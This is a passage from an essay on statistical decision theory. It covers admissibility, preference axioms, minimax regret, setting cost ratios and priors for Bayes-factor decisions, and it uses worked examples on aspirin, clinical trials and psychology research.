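With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the argument for any finite number of states. Each admissible point lies on such a plane that has no attainable risks below it, and the plane's tilt gives the prior.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs extra conditions. Kasy states a version for a compact set of states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its endpoints) and risks that vary continuously. Without compactness, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), some admissible functions are generally not Bayes functions for any prior, although under certain conditions they are limits of Bayes functions. The standard example is the sample mean as an estimate of a normal mean that could be any number. It is admissible under squared-error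 loss, but it is only a limit of Bayes estimates from wider and wider priors.

Rougier warns that an inadmissible function is not necessarily worse than a given admissible one. For example, a test with a small avoidable flaw is inadmissible, but it would be a mistake to replace it with the admissible rule "never diagnose". The prior that the theorem supplies also need not be anyone's belief, because the geometry fixes only the cost ratio divided by the prior odds, and many combinations of the two give the same value.

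A fixed Bayes factor threshold of 10 is admissible in a single problem with two fully specified hypotheses, because it is the best policy for some combination of costs and prior odds. Admissibility therefore gives no reason to reject it.

### Axioms of preference

The second defence starts from preferences. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, defined a person's probabilities by the bets that the person would accept. They showed that someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person with consistent preferences among lotteries with known probabilities acts as if maximising the average of some utility scale. Savage combined the two ideas in 1954 by deriving both the probabilities and the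 utilities from axioms about choices between acts with uncertain results.

Kasy gives a version for risk functions. Suppose a person can rank any two risk functions (completeness) and never prefers one that is higher in every state (monotonicity). The third axiom, independence, requires that for any risk functions R₁, R₂ and R₃ and any weight w above 0 and up to 1,

$$R_1 \succeq R_2 \iff wR_1 + (1-w)R_3 \;\succeq\; wR_2 + (1-w)R_3$$

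where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". In words, if a coin toss decides whether you get R₃ or a choice between R₁ and R₂, the possibility of R₃ shouldn't affect which of the other two you choose. A person who satisfies these axioms ranks risk functions by their Bayes risk under some prior. The proof also needs a continuity condition. Without it, the axioms would allow a researcher who compares tests by their false-claim rates and looks at missed claims only to break ties, and no prior and cost ratio can represent that ranking.

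People often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known example in the 1950s. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides, so independence requires choosing the $1 million option in both pairs or in neither, and no utility scale fits both preferences.

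Savage himself made the inconsistent choices when he first saw the problem, but on reflection he decided that one of them was a mistake and changed it. In his 1959 lecture with the red-eyed flies, he describes the person in his theory as someone who never makes such mistakes, and adds that "we are not quite like that person, we wish we were". Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, also concedes that ordinary people break Savage's rules, but thinks a theory of decision has to assume consistency because the alternative is confusion.

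This is a good reply to the finding that people violate the axioms, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic and nobody revises arithmetic as a result. It is a weaker reply to people who understand the axiom and still reject it, as Allais did, because the justification for such an axiom is that people accept it on reflection. Kasy finds the complete class theorem more convincing than the axioms because avoiding dominated decision functions is plainly sensible, while independence is open to debate.

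Satisfying the axioms also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that in Savage's theory the probabilities are derived mathematically from a pattern of choices and need not correspond to anything in the world. A doctor whose prior is badly wrong can therefore satisfy every axiom and still harm patients.

### The Lindley–Savage argument

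Savage and the British statistician Dennis Lindley also had an argument for people who use classical tests. In Neyman–Pearson theory, a researcher who fixes the false-claim rate α should use the test with the lowest missed-claim rate β, but the theory has no rule for choosing α. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, gives an example with three such tests for one problem, with error rates (α, β) of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). The researcher has to choose between them, and Lindley and Savage asked what a consistent series of such choices would look like.

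Each test corresponds to a point in a square, with α along one side and β along the other. Birnbaum's version of the argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the researcher is indifferent between two different points, P and P′. The second is independence again, which here means that if P and P′ are equally good, a coin toss between P and a third test R is as good as the same toss between P′ and R.

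Taking R to be P′ shows that every point on the line between P and P′ is as good as P. If R is elsewhere, the two coin tosses give points Q and Q′, which lie the same fraction of the way from R to P and from R to P′. The triangles RQQ′ and RPP′ are therefore similar, so QQ′ is parallel to PP′. Moving R around the edge of the square and varying the weight of the coin covers the whole square with parallel lines, and the researcher is indifferent between the points on each line.

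Those are the preferences of someone who minimises Bayes risk, who is in Savage's words "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". For such a person, two tests are equally good when they have the same value of P(H0) L_F α + P(H1) L_M β, so the slope of the lines is −k divided by the prior odds.

The usual practice of fixing α at 5% fails this test. Suppose the data are n independent measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 under H0 and 0.5 under H1. If the sample mean is x̄, then

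$$BF_{10} = \exp\left(\frac{n\bar{x}}{2} - \frac{n}{8}\right)$$

A one-sided 5% test rejects H0 when x̄ exceeds 1.645/√n. The table compares this test with the best rule for someone with even prior odds and the previous section's cost ratio of 3.67, which is to claim H1 when BF10 exceeds 3.67.

| | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test: rejects H0 when x̄ exceeds | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 5% test: BF10 at that point | 3.6 | 0.014 |
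| 5% test: missed-claim rate | 36% | 0.04% |
| Best rule: false-claim rate | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Best rule: missed-claim rate | 36% | 1.3% |

With 16 measurements, the 5% test and the best rule are almost identical. With 100, the 5% test rejects H0 when x̄ is only 0.17, which is much closer to 0 than to 0.5. The test rejects H0 at the boundary even though the data there favour H0 by 72 to 1.

When the prior odds are even, the Bayes factor at the boundary equals the cost ratio that the test implies. A researcher who uses the 5% level at both sample sizes therefore treats a false claim as 3.6 times as bad as a missed one in the small study, and a missed claim as 72 times as bad as a false one in the large study. There is no obvious reason why collecting more data would reverse the costs. If a missed claim costs 1 and a false claim 3.67, the 5% test has a Bayes risk of 0.092 at n = 100, compared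 with 0.012 for the best rule.

### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum accepted the mathematics but denied that it applies to most scientific work. He distinguished deciding *to* do something from deciding *that* something is true. A lamp manufacturer who withholds a batch from sale after testing 25 lamps makes the first kind of decision, and a geneticist who concludes that two genes lie on the same chromosome makes the second. The geneticist's "reject H0" is a report about evidence, and its meaning depends on the error rates of the test that produced it.

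He supported this with his own preferences. In some studies he would prefer a test with error rates of (0.05, 0.05) to one with (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and he would be indifferent between the last two. The first test always gives strong evidence, but each of the others may give only weak evidence. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the last two tests gives overall error rates of (0.05, 0.05), so under the Lindley–Savage assumptions he should be indifferent between all three. In other studies he would have the opposite preference, because only the last two tests can settle a question conclusively.

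Smith replied that Birnbaum had dropped the assumption that a test's evidential value depends only on α and β, and that this assumption was never tenable. Two results may both be significant at 5% when one is borderline and the other overwhelming. Their evidential value depends on the likelihood ratio of the actual data. Smith saw the Lindley–Savage argument as an attempt to convert people who already judged tests by their error rates. He thought the real case for Savage's theory rested on the axioms.

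In Birnbaum's example, the (0.05, 0.05) test gives a BF10 of 19 or 1/19. The (0.1, 0) test gives 10 if it rejects H0 and rules out H1 otherwise. The (0, 0.1) test either rules out H0 or gives 1/10. A Bayesian who knows how the coin landed knows which test produced the result and can use that knowledge. So Birnbaum's second preference, for the chance of a conclusive answer, is coherent.

The first preference is harder to defend. Someone who tosses the coin and then forgets how it landed is left with a (0.05, 0.05) test, so preferring that test to the coin toss means preferring not to know which test one used.

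Birnbaum does show that the argument applies only to people who act on a test's result and suffer the loss if it is wrong. A researcher who only reports the strength of the evidence has no loss table, and the argument gives no reason to adopt one.

### Incoherence without bets

Scientists who don't bet may also wonder why a Dutch book should worry them. Malinsky (2015) takes this complaint seriously in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, which examines a theorem by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. They treat a preference for one test over another as a willingness to swap one test's risk for the other's, and show that someone who uses the 5% level at every sample size will accept a combination of swaps that is certain to lose.

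The combination multiplies each swap by some number, and Malinsky can't find anything in a laboratory that these numbers could represent. They can't be the number of times the scientist runs each test, since nobody can run a test 2.7 times, and repeating it on the same data adds no information. They could be the probabilities of choosing each test at random, but then the argument would rest on a disputed principle about randomly chosen tests. He concludes that the theorem gives a non-Bayesian no compelling reason to change.

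But he finds another argument in the same mathematics, one that needs no bets, coin tosses or priors. Classical statisticians already accept that a test is worse if another test has lower risk in every state. Malinsky applies this to the total risk of several studies. Suppose a researcher runs both studies in the table above, one with 16 measurements and one with 100. Testing both at the 5% level gives a total false-claim rate of 10% and a total missed-claim rate of 36.2%. Suppose the researcher instead claims H1 in either study whenever that study's BF10 exceeds 2.

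| | False claims, n = 16 | False claims, n = 100 | Total | Missed claims, n = 16 | Missed claims, n = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 36.1% | 0.04% | 36.2% |
| BF10 above 2 | 8.9% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 25.7% | 0.9% | 26.6% |

The second policy makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better whatever the cost ratio and prior probability of H1. So even a scientist who doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses has a reason to lower α as the sample grows. Malinsky makes the same criticism of the five-standard-deviation rule in particle physics, which many journals apply to claims of an observation regardless of how much data the experiment has collected.

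The argument assumes that errors in the two studies matter equally. If the large study tests a drug that could save many lives and the small one is a classroom exercise, adding up their errors makes little sense. But a researcher who objects for this reason is already thinking about costs, which a fixed 5% level also ignores.

### Minimax regret

Some decision theorists, notably the economist Charles Manski, accept Wald's framework but reject the prior. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) calls Bayesian inference logically coherent and well motivated when the prior has a credible foundation, but points out that Bayesians have long struggled to say where credible priors come from. His alternative is minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951. An action's regret in a given state is how much worse it is than the best action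 in that state. This criterion selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 40% and 90%. Under the maximin criterion, which compares only the worst cases, the doctor would choose A because it cures at least 50%. But A could be 40 percentage points worse than B, while B could be at most 20 points worse than A, so under minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall, the doctor would choose B. A health service that can split its patients between treatments would, by Manski's formula, give B to two thirds of them and A to the rest.

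When the doctor has trial data, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm from that choice. In common settings the minimax-regret rule is close to choosing the treatment that did better in the trial. Manski's example is an early trial of lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of 99 patients died on the drugs and 25 of 100 died on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's investigators reported no benefit. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have read the result as suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs, since there was not yet an established treatment to favour by default. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. That doesn't make the earlier choice wrong on the evidence available at the time, but it does show that a trial of 199 patients leaves a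 lot of uncertainty.

Minimax regret can also greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov reconsidered a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients. Its planners had accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of 5 percentage points in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Using that figure and a welfare function that also counted a side effect of surgery, Manski and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough.

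In the example with means of 0 and 0.5, the minimax-regret rule sets β equal to 3.67 × α, since otherwise the researcher could reduce the larger regret by slightly increasing the smaller one. With 16 measurements, this gives a false-claim rate of 7.7% and a missed-claim rate of 28%. As expected from the complete class theorem, this rule is also a Bayes rule, and it is the best choice for someone who gives H1 a prior probability of 0.61. With 100 measurements, the false-claim rate is 0.32% and the corresponding prior probability is 0.54.

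A Bayesian will object that the probability of a hypothesis shouldn't depend on how many measurements someone plans to take. Minimax regret does violate independence, and its lines of equally good tests are not parallel. Manski can answer that he never claimed to describe anyone's beliefs, and that a rule with a known worst case is better than one that relies on an invented prior. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when data are scarce. At n = 16 the false-claim rate is 7.7% under minimax regret and 5.0% under the Bayes rule with even prior odds. At n = 100 the rates are 0.32% and 0.29%.

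## Naming the actions and setting their costs and benefits

To minimise expected loss, researchers first have to specify the losses. Schwaferts and Augustin give a procedure for finding them that begins with the possible actions. Researchers more often begin with a pair of hypotheses, usually "no effect" and "some effect", and then ask what to do about the result.

### From actions to hypotheses

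In the aspirin example, the two actions are giving people aspirin to prevent heart attacks and not giving it. After writing these down, the researcher describes the planned study and the parameter it will estimate, which here can be x, the number of heart attacks that aspirin prevents per 1,000 people over ten years. The researcher also chooses a prior distribution for x and reports the information it is based on.

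The researcher then asks which action would be better for each possible value of x. Schwaferts and Augustin give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose aspirin causes 4 serious bleeds per 1,000 people, and a bleed is as bad as a heart attack. If x is 0, people should not take aspirin, because it would cause bleeds without any benefit. If x is 10, they should take it. The two actions are equally good when x is 4, so H0 is the hypothesis that x is at most 4, and H1 is that x is more than 4.

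This H0 is different from "no effect". If aspirin prevents 3 heart attacks per 1,000 people, it works but does more harm than good, so x = 3 belongs to H0. The prior odds also follow from the prior on x. If that prior gives a probability of one third to values above 4, the prior odds of H1 are 1 to 2.

The next step is to describe the consequences of the two errors, which are giving aspirin when H0 is true and withholding it when H1 is true. Suppose earlier research suggests that aspirin prevents either hardly any heart attacks (H0) or about 6 per 1,000 people (H1). The first error causes about 4 bleeds per 1,000 people. The second leaves 6 heart attacks unprevented but avoids 4 bleeds, a net loss of 2. The cost ratio k is 4/2 = 2.

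This calculation assumes that all false claims are equally bad and that all missed claims are equally bad. Schwaferts and Augustin advise researchers to state this assumption openly, since it can lead to mistakes when the loss varies a lot within a hypothesis. They also recommend preregistering all of these choices by recording them publicly before collecting data.

A doctor can use a published Bayes factor only if the study's parameter matters for the doctor's decision, its hypotheses have the same border as the doctor's, and its within-model priors fit what the doctor knows. If all three hold, the doctor multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds and compares the result with k. If not, the doctor has to analyze the original data, which is one reason Schwaferts and Augustin ask researchers to publish their data.

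Some researchers will be unable to name any actions. Schwaferts and Augustin suggest that there may then be no decision to guide, and that describing the data may be enough. For example, a psychologist who studies whether people read one kind of sentence faster than another can report just an estimate and a Bayes factor.

Sometimes, though, costs are hard to set because the question is too broad. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects to cost analysis because the costs of falsely concluding that there is global warming are intractable, since they differ between the many decisions that depend on it. That is a good objection to using a single cost ratio for "there is global warming". But a city deciding how high to build a sea wall and a farmer choosing which crop to plant can each name their actions and estimate the costs, then use the same evidence with different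 values of k.

### A range for the cost ratio

Few doctors could justify setting k to exactly 2 rather than 3. Schwaferts and Augustin therefore let the researcher give an interval from the lowest to the highest reasonable value of k. If every value in the interval leads to the same action, the researcher should take that action. Otherwise, they recommend withholding the decision.

Suppose the doctors think aspirin, if it is worth giving, prevents between 4.5 and 6 heart attacks per 1,000 people. The net loss from withholding it is then between 0.5 and 2, and k is between 2 and 8. The doctors should therefore give aspirin if the posterior odds of H1 are above 8 and withhold it if they are below 2. The table shows three cases, using the earlier prior odds of 1 to 2.

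| Posterior odds of H1 | Probability of H1 | BF10 | Best action if k = 2 | Best action if k = 8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 20 | Aspirin | Aspirin | Aspirin |
| 5 | 0.83 | 10 | Aspirin | No aspirin | Withheld |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | No aspirin | No aspirin | No aspirin |

Even a fourfold range for k may leave few results undecided. In the earlier example of 20 coin flips, with even prior odds and k between 2 and 8, only 5 heads and 15 heads leave the decision open.

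Doctors in the middle row can collect more data or find out more about the costs. A second study with a BF10 above 1.6 would raise the odds above 8, and one with a BF10 below 0.4 would lower them below 2. Better records of bleeding might show that k is at most 4, and odds of 5 would then be enough to give aspirin. Schwaferts and Augustin ask researchers to report that they first withheld the decision and what they did next.

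One problem with this is that withholding a decision has consequences too. People who are not taking aspirin stay off it in the meantime, so for them the delay has the same effect as a decision against aspirin. The interval doesn't account for this, but we can by treating waiting as a third action with its own cost.

The other is that a strict Bayesian has no need to stop. Uncertainty about a loss can be averaged like any other uncertainty. If the net loss from withholding aspirin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, its average is 1.25, and k is 4/1.25 = 3.2. With posterior odds of 5, the doctors should give aspirin. (The midpoint of the interval for k, which is 5, would be the wrong number to use, because expected loss depends on the average losses and not on their average ratio.)

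Schwaferts (2022), in *Improving Practical Relevance of Bayes Factors*, answers this by distinguishing between simplifying something one understands and putting a precise number on something one doesn't. The first is normal in science, but the second is arbitrary, and "equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2" may be an example of it. He has a point, but someone who has to treat a patient today must choose anyway, and averaging over that range is a reasonable way to do it. The interval is more useful for checking whether a disagreement about costs affects the decision.

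### Money, health, preferences and conventions

Losses are easiest to set when the consequences are sums of money. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, imagines a company that can adopt an innovation for $10,000. The company's prior for the benefit is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $100,000, and an experiment will give an unbiased estimate of the benefit. Suppose the standard error is also $100,000. The posterior mean is then half the estimate, so the company should adopt the innovation if the estimate is above $20,000. The estimate would have to be above about $196,000 to be significant at the 5% level.

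Dollars can serve as utilities here because Gelman assumes the sums are small relative to the size of the company. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt it, the loss would hurt the company much more than gaining $100,000 would help it, and the company would need a different scale.

Machete applies the same reasoning to a factory that tests its devices before selling them. The factory weighs the cost of rejecting a good device against the cost of passing a faulty one and picks the cut-off with the lowest expected cost. In both worked cases, the best cut-off produces false alarms more than 7% of the time, so the usual 5% level would have been too strict.

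Machete doubts that this carries over to drug trials, where it seems more reasonable to minimise the rate of false positives than to assign them a cost. But a regulator who cared only about false positives would approve nothing, since that is the only way to reduce the rate to zero. A regulator who accepts a rate of 5% or 1% is already giving some weight to patients who would otherwise miss out on an effective drug.

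For medical decisions, the losses can be counts of health outcomes, such as the bleeds and heart attacks above. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* (2007) states the rule using the ratio of a treatment's benefit to its harm, which is 1/k. The higher this ratio, the less certain doctors need to be that a finding is true before they accept it. For example, a ratio of 1.5 gives a cut-off of 0.4.

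Trials can supply the counts, but someone still has to judge how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack. Health economists often get these judgments by asking people. In one method, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a condition and taking a treatment that either cures it or kills them. The highest risk of death they would accept measures how bad the condition is. If patients would accept a 3% risk to avoid the after-effects of a heart attack and a 1% risk to avoid those of a bleed, then a bleed is a third as bad.

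The 4 bleeds now count as 1.3 heart attacks, so the border between H0 and H1 moves from 4 to 1.3. The loss from a false claim falls to 1.3, the loss from a missed claim rises to 3.2–4.7, and k drops from 2–8 to 0.29–0.42. H1 now covers more values of x, so its probability can't be lower than before. Doctors should therefore give aspirin in all three rows of the table, including the row where the odds were even.

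It matters whose preferences go into the calculation. In *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*, Hopkins (2025) gives the example of sport, where an athlete may care most about this season's results, medical staff about injuries, and a funding body about cost. He recommends stating whose values an analysis uses and, if people disagree, running a separate analysis for each. The data analysis stays the same. As *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (2021) notes, the posterior distribution depends only on the data and the prior, so researchers can agree on it while disagreeing about the decision rule.

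The last source is convention. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed that researchers who test at the 5% level should accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect, and many did. Arslan and Zenker (2024) argue that Cohen unintentionally contributed to the wide acceptance of very uneven error rates in behavioural science. Cohen chose 20% because limited resources keep researchers from collecting larger samples. Arslan and Zenker think this explains the number but doesn't justify it. They accept that the convention can look reasonable to a single researcher, but consider it unreasonable for a whole field, given how often published effects fail to replicate.

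In a one-sided test of a normal mean with these two error rates, the BF10 at the boundary is about 2.7. The implied k is therefore about 2.7 with even prior odds and 0.27 with prior odds of 1 to 10, rather than 4, the ratio of the error rates.

### Utilities for basic research

The main action for a laboratory that studies memory or grammar is to publish a claim. The consequences are hard to quantify because there are no clinical events, such as bleeds, to count.

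In *Beyond statistical inference*, Killeen (2006) tries to infer psychologists' values from what their journals do. His decision matrix has two actions, acting as if there is an effect or refraining, and two states, effect or no effect. Editors reject trivial effects however small the p-value, so a true positive must be worth substantially more than zero. They allow false positives only 5% of the time, so a false positive must be costly. Results that show no effect are difficult to publish, so a true negative must be worth less than a true positive. Killeen thinks a false negative mainly disappoints the scientist who missed the effect. From best to worst, the outcomes are true positive, true negative, false negative and false positive.

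Killeen says that a ranking is not enough for a decision. Utilities in the same order can give different values of k. Both sets of illustrative utilities from Schad and colleagues follow his order, but one gives a k of 3.67 and the other 1.33. Utilities of 10, 1, −1 and −2 also follow it and give a k of 0.27.

He therefore proposes a utility that depends on the size of an effect, combined with the probability of replicating it. He finds that ordinary significance testing is a special case that ignores effect size and in which a false positive costs about ten times what a true positive is worth. If refraining is worth zero in both states, a ratio of ten means that k is 10, so the probability of an effect has to exceed 0.91.

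Utilities inferred from what journals publish may reflect bad editorial priorities. Killeen's matrix gives null results little value because editors seldom publish them, but many scientists think editors should publish more of them. A decision function with these utilities would reproduce the same preference against null results.

Schad and colleagues call their own utilities arbitrary and would like their field to develop a procedure for choosing utilities on theoretical grounds. Using a conventional threshold instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the threshold also implies a cost ratio. A researcher who has to decide therefore has good reason to write the utilities down, though this doesn't make any particular set of utilities correct. Schad and colleagues say that researchers who can't construct useful utilities probably shouldn't be making decisions.

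Some costs in basic research may be easier to estimate for a whole field than for a single claim. *Optimizing Research Payoff* models the total payoff from a line of research as a function of sample sizes, significance levels and other choices. Larger samples make each study more reliable but leave resources for fewer studies, so the studies that are never run count as a cost of larger samples. The model still needs information about the research area that is often hard to get.

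### Points for effect sizes

Hopkins proposes a scale meant to work for any kind of effect. Effects at the thresholds for small, moderate, large, very large and extremely large are worth 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. These points are based on counts out of 10. A treatment at the threshold for a small effect prevents 1 injury in every 10, or wins an athlete 1 extra medal in every 10 competitions, and one at the threshold for a large effect prevents 5 injuries or wins 5 extra medals.

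Each range of effects gets the point value of its midpoint, so a trivial benefit scores 0.5 and a small one scores 2. Hopkins weights harms 5 times as heavily as benefits unless the stakes are unusually low or high, so a trivial harm scores −2.5 and a small one scores −10. The user multiplies each range's points by its posterior probability, adds the results, and adopts the treatment if the total is at least 1.

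Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of a small benefit, 25% of a trivial benefit, 10% of a trivial harm and 5% of a small harm. If harms count five times as much as benefits of the same size, its score is 1.2 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5, or about 0.58, which is too low, so the user should reject it. If harms and benefits counted equally, the score would be about 1.18, and the user should adopt it.

Side effects go on the same scale. An athlete who would give up a small gain in performance to avoid stomach trouble scores it −1, and the user multiplies that score by the proportion of athletes who get it. The money and time a treatment takes count as a side effect that always happens. Hopkins does not score catastrophes such as death or a career-ending injury, and recommends not using a treatment that risks them.

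The weights have little support. Hopkins argues that the counts are concrete, that equal spacing is the simplest choice when nobody has measured people's preferences, and that researchers commonly code ordered categories this way. The weights are plausible for injuries, since preventing five is about five times as good as preventing one. They are much less plausible for standardised differences between groups, where the thresholds are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2 and 4 standard deviations. Raising an effect from 2 to 4 standard deviations adds two points, the same as raising it from 0.2 to 0.6. Hopkins says that nobody has validated the scheme empirically, and he recommends it as an aid to structured thinking.

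The weights given to harms and benefits can matter more when the effect estimate is imprecise. In one example, a new warm-up routine appears to cut the injury rate by 30%, but the estimate is imprecise. The score is 1.5 if harms count five times as much as benefits, 0.9 if they count seven times as much and 0.3 if they count nine times as much, so the recommendation depends on a weight that the user chose more or less arbitrarily. With a more precise estimate of the same effect, the score is 2.9 with a factor of 5 and 2.7 with a factor of 9, so the choice of weight hardly matters.

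### Common mistakes

Schwaferts observes that many Bayes factors use the same default hypotheses that critics of significance testing had already attacked for lacking practical relevance. Suppose a very large trial estimates that aspirin prevents 2 heart attacks per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.4. A researcher who compares "exactly no effect" with a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5, will get a BF10 of nearly 20,000, which is above any threshold in use. But if aspirin causes 4 bleeds per 1,000 people and a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the probability that it does more good than harm is below one in a million. The Bayes factor is correct, but it only measures the evidence that aspirin has some effect on heart attacks, and the patient needs to know whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

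Another mistake is to leave out a benefit. Suppose aspirin, when it works, prevents 6 heart attacks and 2 strokes per 1,000 people, and a stroke is as bad as a heart attack. The loss from withholding it is then 4 and k is 1. An analyst who forgets the strokes will use a k of 2 and demand too much evidence.

The opposite mistake is to count the same harm twice. Suppose there are no strokes to prevent, so the net benefit is 2. An analyst might score giving aspirin as +2 if it works, because it prevents heart attacks, and withholding it as −2, because the heart attacks happen. The difference between the actions is then 4 instead of the correct 2, and k falls from 2 to 1. Hopkins notes that scoring both actions this way throughout doubles the expected utility without changing the decision, but this holds only if the analyst also doubles the harms and any minimum score. The safest approach is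 to score both actions from the same starting point, such as the patient's health without treatment.

People can also choose the costs after seeing the result. If the posterior odds are 5, a doctor who likes aspirin can set k to 4, and one who dislikes it can set k to 6. Both values sound reasonable, and nobody could tell that the doctor had worked backwards. Coles (2019) describes a related debate about significance levels, in which Daniël Lakens and colleagues argued that researchers may use different levels for different problems as long as they justify them before collecting data. Hopkins warns users not to lower the weight on harms just to make the expected number of harmed people look acceptable.

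Researchers who withhold a decision and then try to narrow the range for k face the same temptation, since they already know which values would settle the decision. They can ask someone who hasn't seen the data to narrow it for them. If they learn something new about the costs after the study, they should use it but report the decision under both the old and the new values.

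## Obtaining model probabilities that can be acted on

The decision rule needs a posterior probability of H1 as well as the costs. The inputs to that probability can be unreliable because the prior odds are often a guess, the Bayes factor depends on the within-model priors, and software sometimes computes the Bayes factor wrongly.

### Prior model probabilities

Most analysts give the models equal prior probabilities. Schad and colleagues do so in their simulations "for simplicity". Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) remark in *On Bayes factor functions* that analysts often assign equal probabilities, or report only the Bayes factor, to avoid having to choose prior probabilities. Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014) write in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model* that statisticians rarely discuss these probabilities, even though they directly affect the result.

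Even odds are a reasonable default when nothing favours either hypothesis, but they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A researcher who compares "no effect" with "some effect" gives each a probability of 0.5. Another might compare "no effect", "positive effect" and "negative effect" and give each a probability of one third, so that "some effect" has a probability of two thirds. With the illustrative cost ratio of 3.67 from earlier, this change lowers the BF10 needed to claim an effect from 3.67 to 1.83.

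Base rates from past studies are better if the record is complete. Suppose a share p of the hypotheses that a field tests are true, and studies report an effect for 60% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. If 20% of all studies report an effect, then 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20, so p is 0.27. In a journal where 90% of studies report an effect, the same equation gives a p of 1.55, which is impossible. Either studies detect far more than 60% of true effects, or the journal has left out most of the studies that found no effect. Preregistered studies are a safer source, and a company that logs all its online experiments can fit its priors to them.

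For a new kind of hypothesis, expert judgement may be the only source of prior probabilities. One way to get them is to ask how large a Bayes factor in favour of the hypothesis would bring the expert to even odds. An expert who says 20 has prior odds of 1 to 20. If the hypotheses are ranges of values, the expert can instead draw a distribution for the effect and read off the probability of each range. A point hypothesis such as "exactly zero" always needs a separate judgement, because a smooth distribution gives any single value a probability of zero.

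### The break-even prior

Experts disagree and base rates are rough, so it helps to turn the calculation around and ask how probable H1 had to be beforehand for the claim to be right. Someone should act on H1 when BF10 times the prior odds exceeds k. Solving for the prior probability gives

$$P(H_1) > \frac{k}{k + BF_{10}}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even prior. With k = 3.67, it is 0.53 after 15 heads in 20 flips (BF10 = 3.2) and 0.26 after 16 heads (BF10 = 10.3). Someone whose prior probability that the coin is biased is between 0.3 and 0.5 should call it biased after 16 heads but not after 15, and doesn't have to choose an exact value.

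The break-even prior should be the standard sensitivity check for a decision. An analyst computes it for every defensible Bayes factor and for the lowest and highest reasonable k, then compares the results with the range of plausible priors. For 16 heads and a k between 2 and 8, the break-even prior runs from 0.16 to 0.44. Readers can use it without accepting the analyst's prior, since they only need to know whether their own prior is above or below the break-even value.

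### Why a vague prior favours H0

*Bayes factors*, a textbook chapter adapted from the paper by Schad and colleagues, gives an example using the N400, an electrical brain response to words. Its size depends on how predictable the word is. If H1 gives the effect of predictability a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 microvolts, the estimated effect in one data set is 2.33 microvolts and BF10 is 51. If the standard deviation is 500, the estimate is almost the same, at 2.37, but BF10 is 0.56. With k = 3.67, the break-even prior probability of H1 therefore rises from 0.07 to 0.87.

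An approximate formula shows why. Suppose an experiment gives an estimate that is z standard errors from zero, the standard error is s, and the prior under H1 is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Then

$$BF_{10} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)$$

As τ grows, the exponential levels off but the square root keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/τ. Once the prior is much wider than the standard error, making it 100 times wider divides BF10 by about 100. In the N400 example, BF10 fell by a factor of 91.

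A prior standard deviation of 500 microvolts, which may look like a modest admission of ignorance, implies an even chance that the effect is larger than 337 microvolts in one direction or the other. The signal itself has a standard deviation of only 8 to 15. With that prior, H1 predicts the data very poorly, and H0 looks good by comparison. As the prior standard deviation τ shrinks to zero, H1 turns into H0 and BF10 approaches 1. The evidence for an effect therefore peaks at an intermediate width. Among the chapter's eleven priors, which ran from 1 to 100 microvolts, the peak was at 2.5.

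The default priors in popular software have a milder version of this problem. They usually give the standardised effect size (the effect divided by the standard deviation) a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Klauer and colleagues calculate that even the version meant for small effects puts more than 5% of its probability on effects larger than 6 standard deviations, which is far larger than is realistic in psychology. This pushes the Bayes factor towards H0. They propose priors with thinner tails that peak, in both directions, at an effect size the researcher names in advance. They accept that a peak at zero makes sense for effects like extrasensory perception, which must be tiny if it exists at all.

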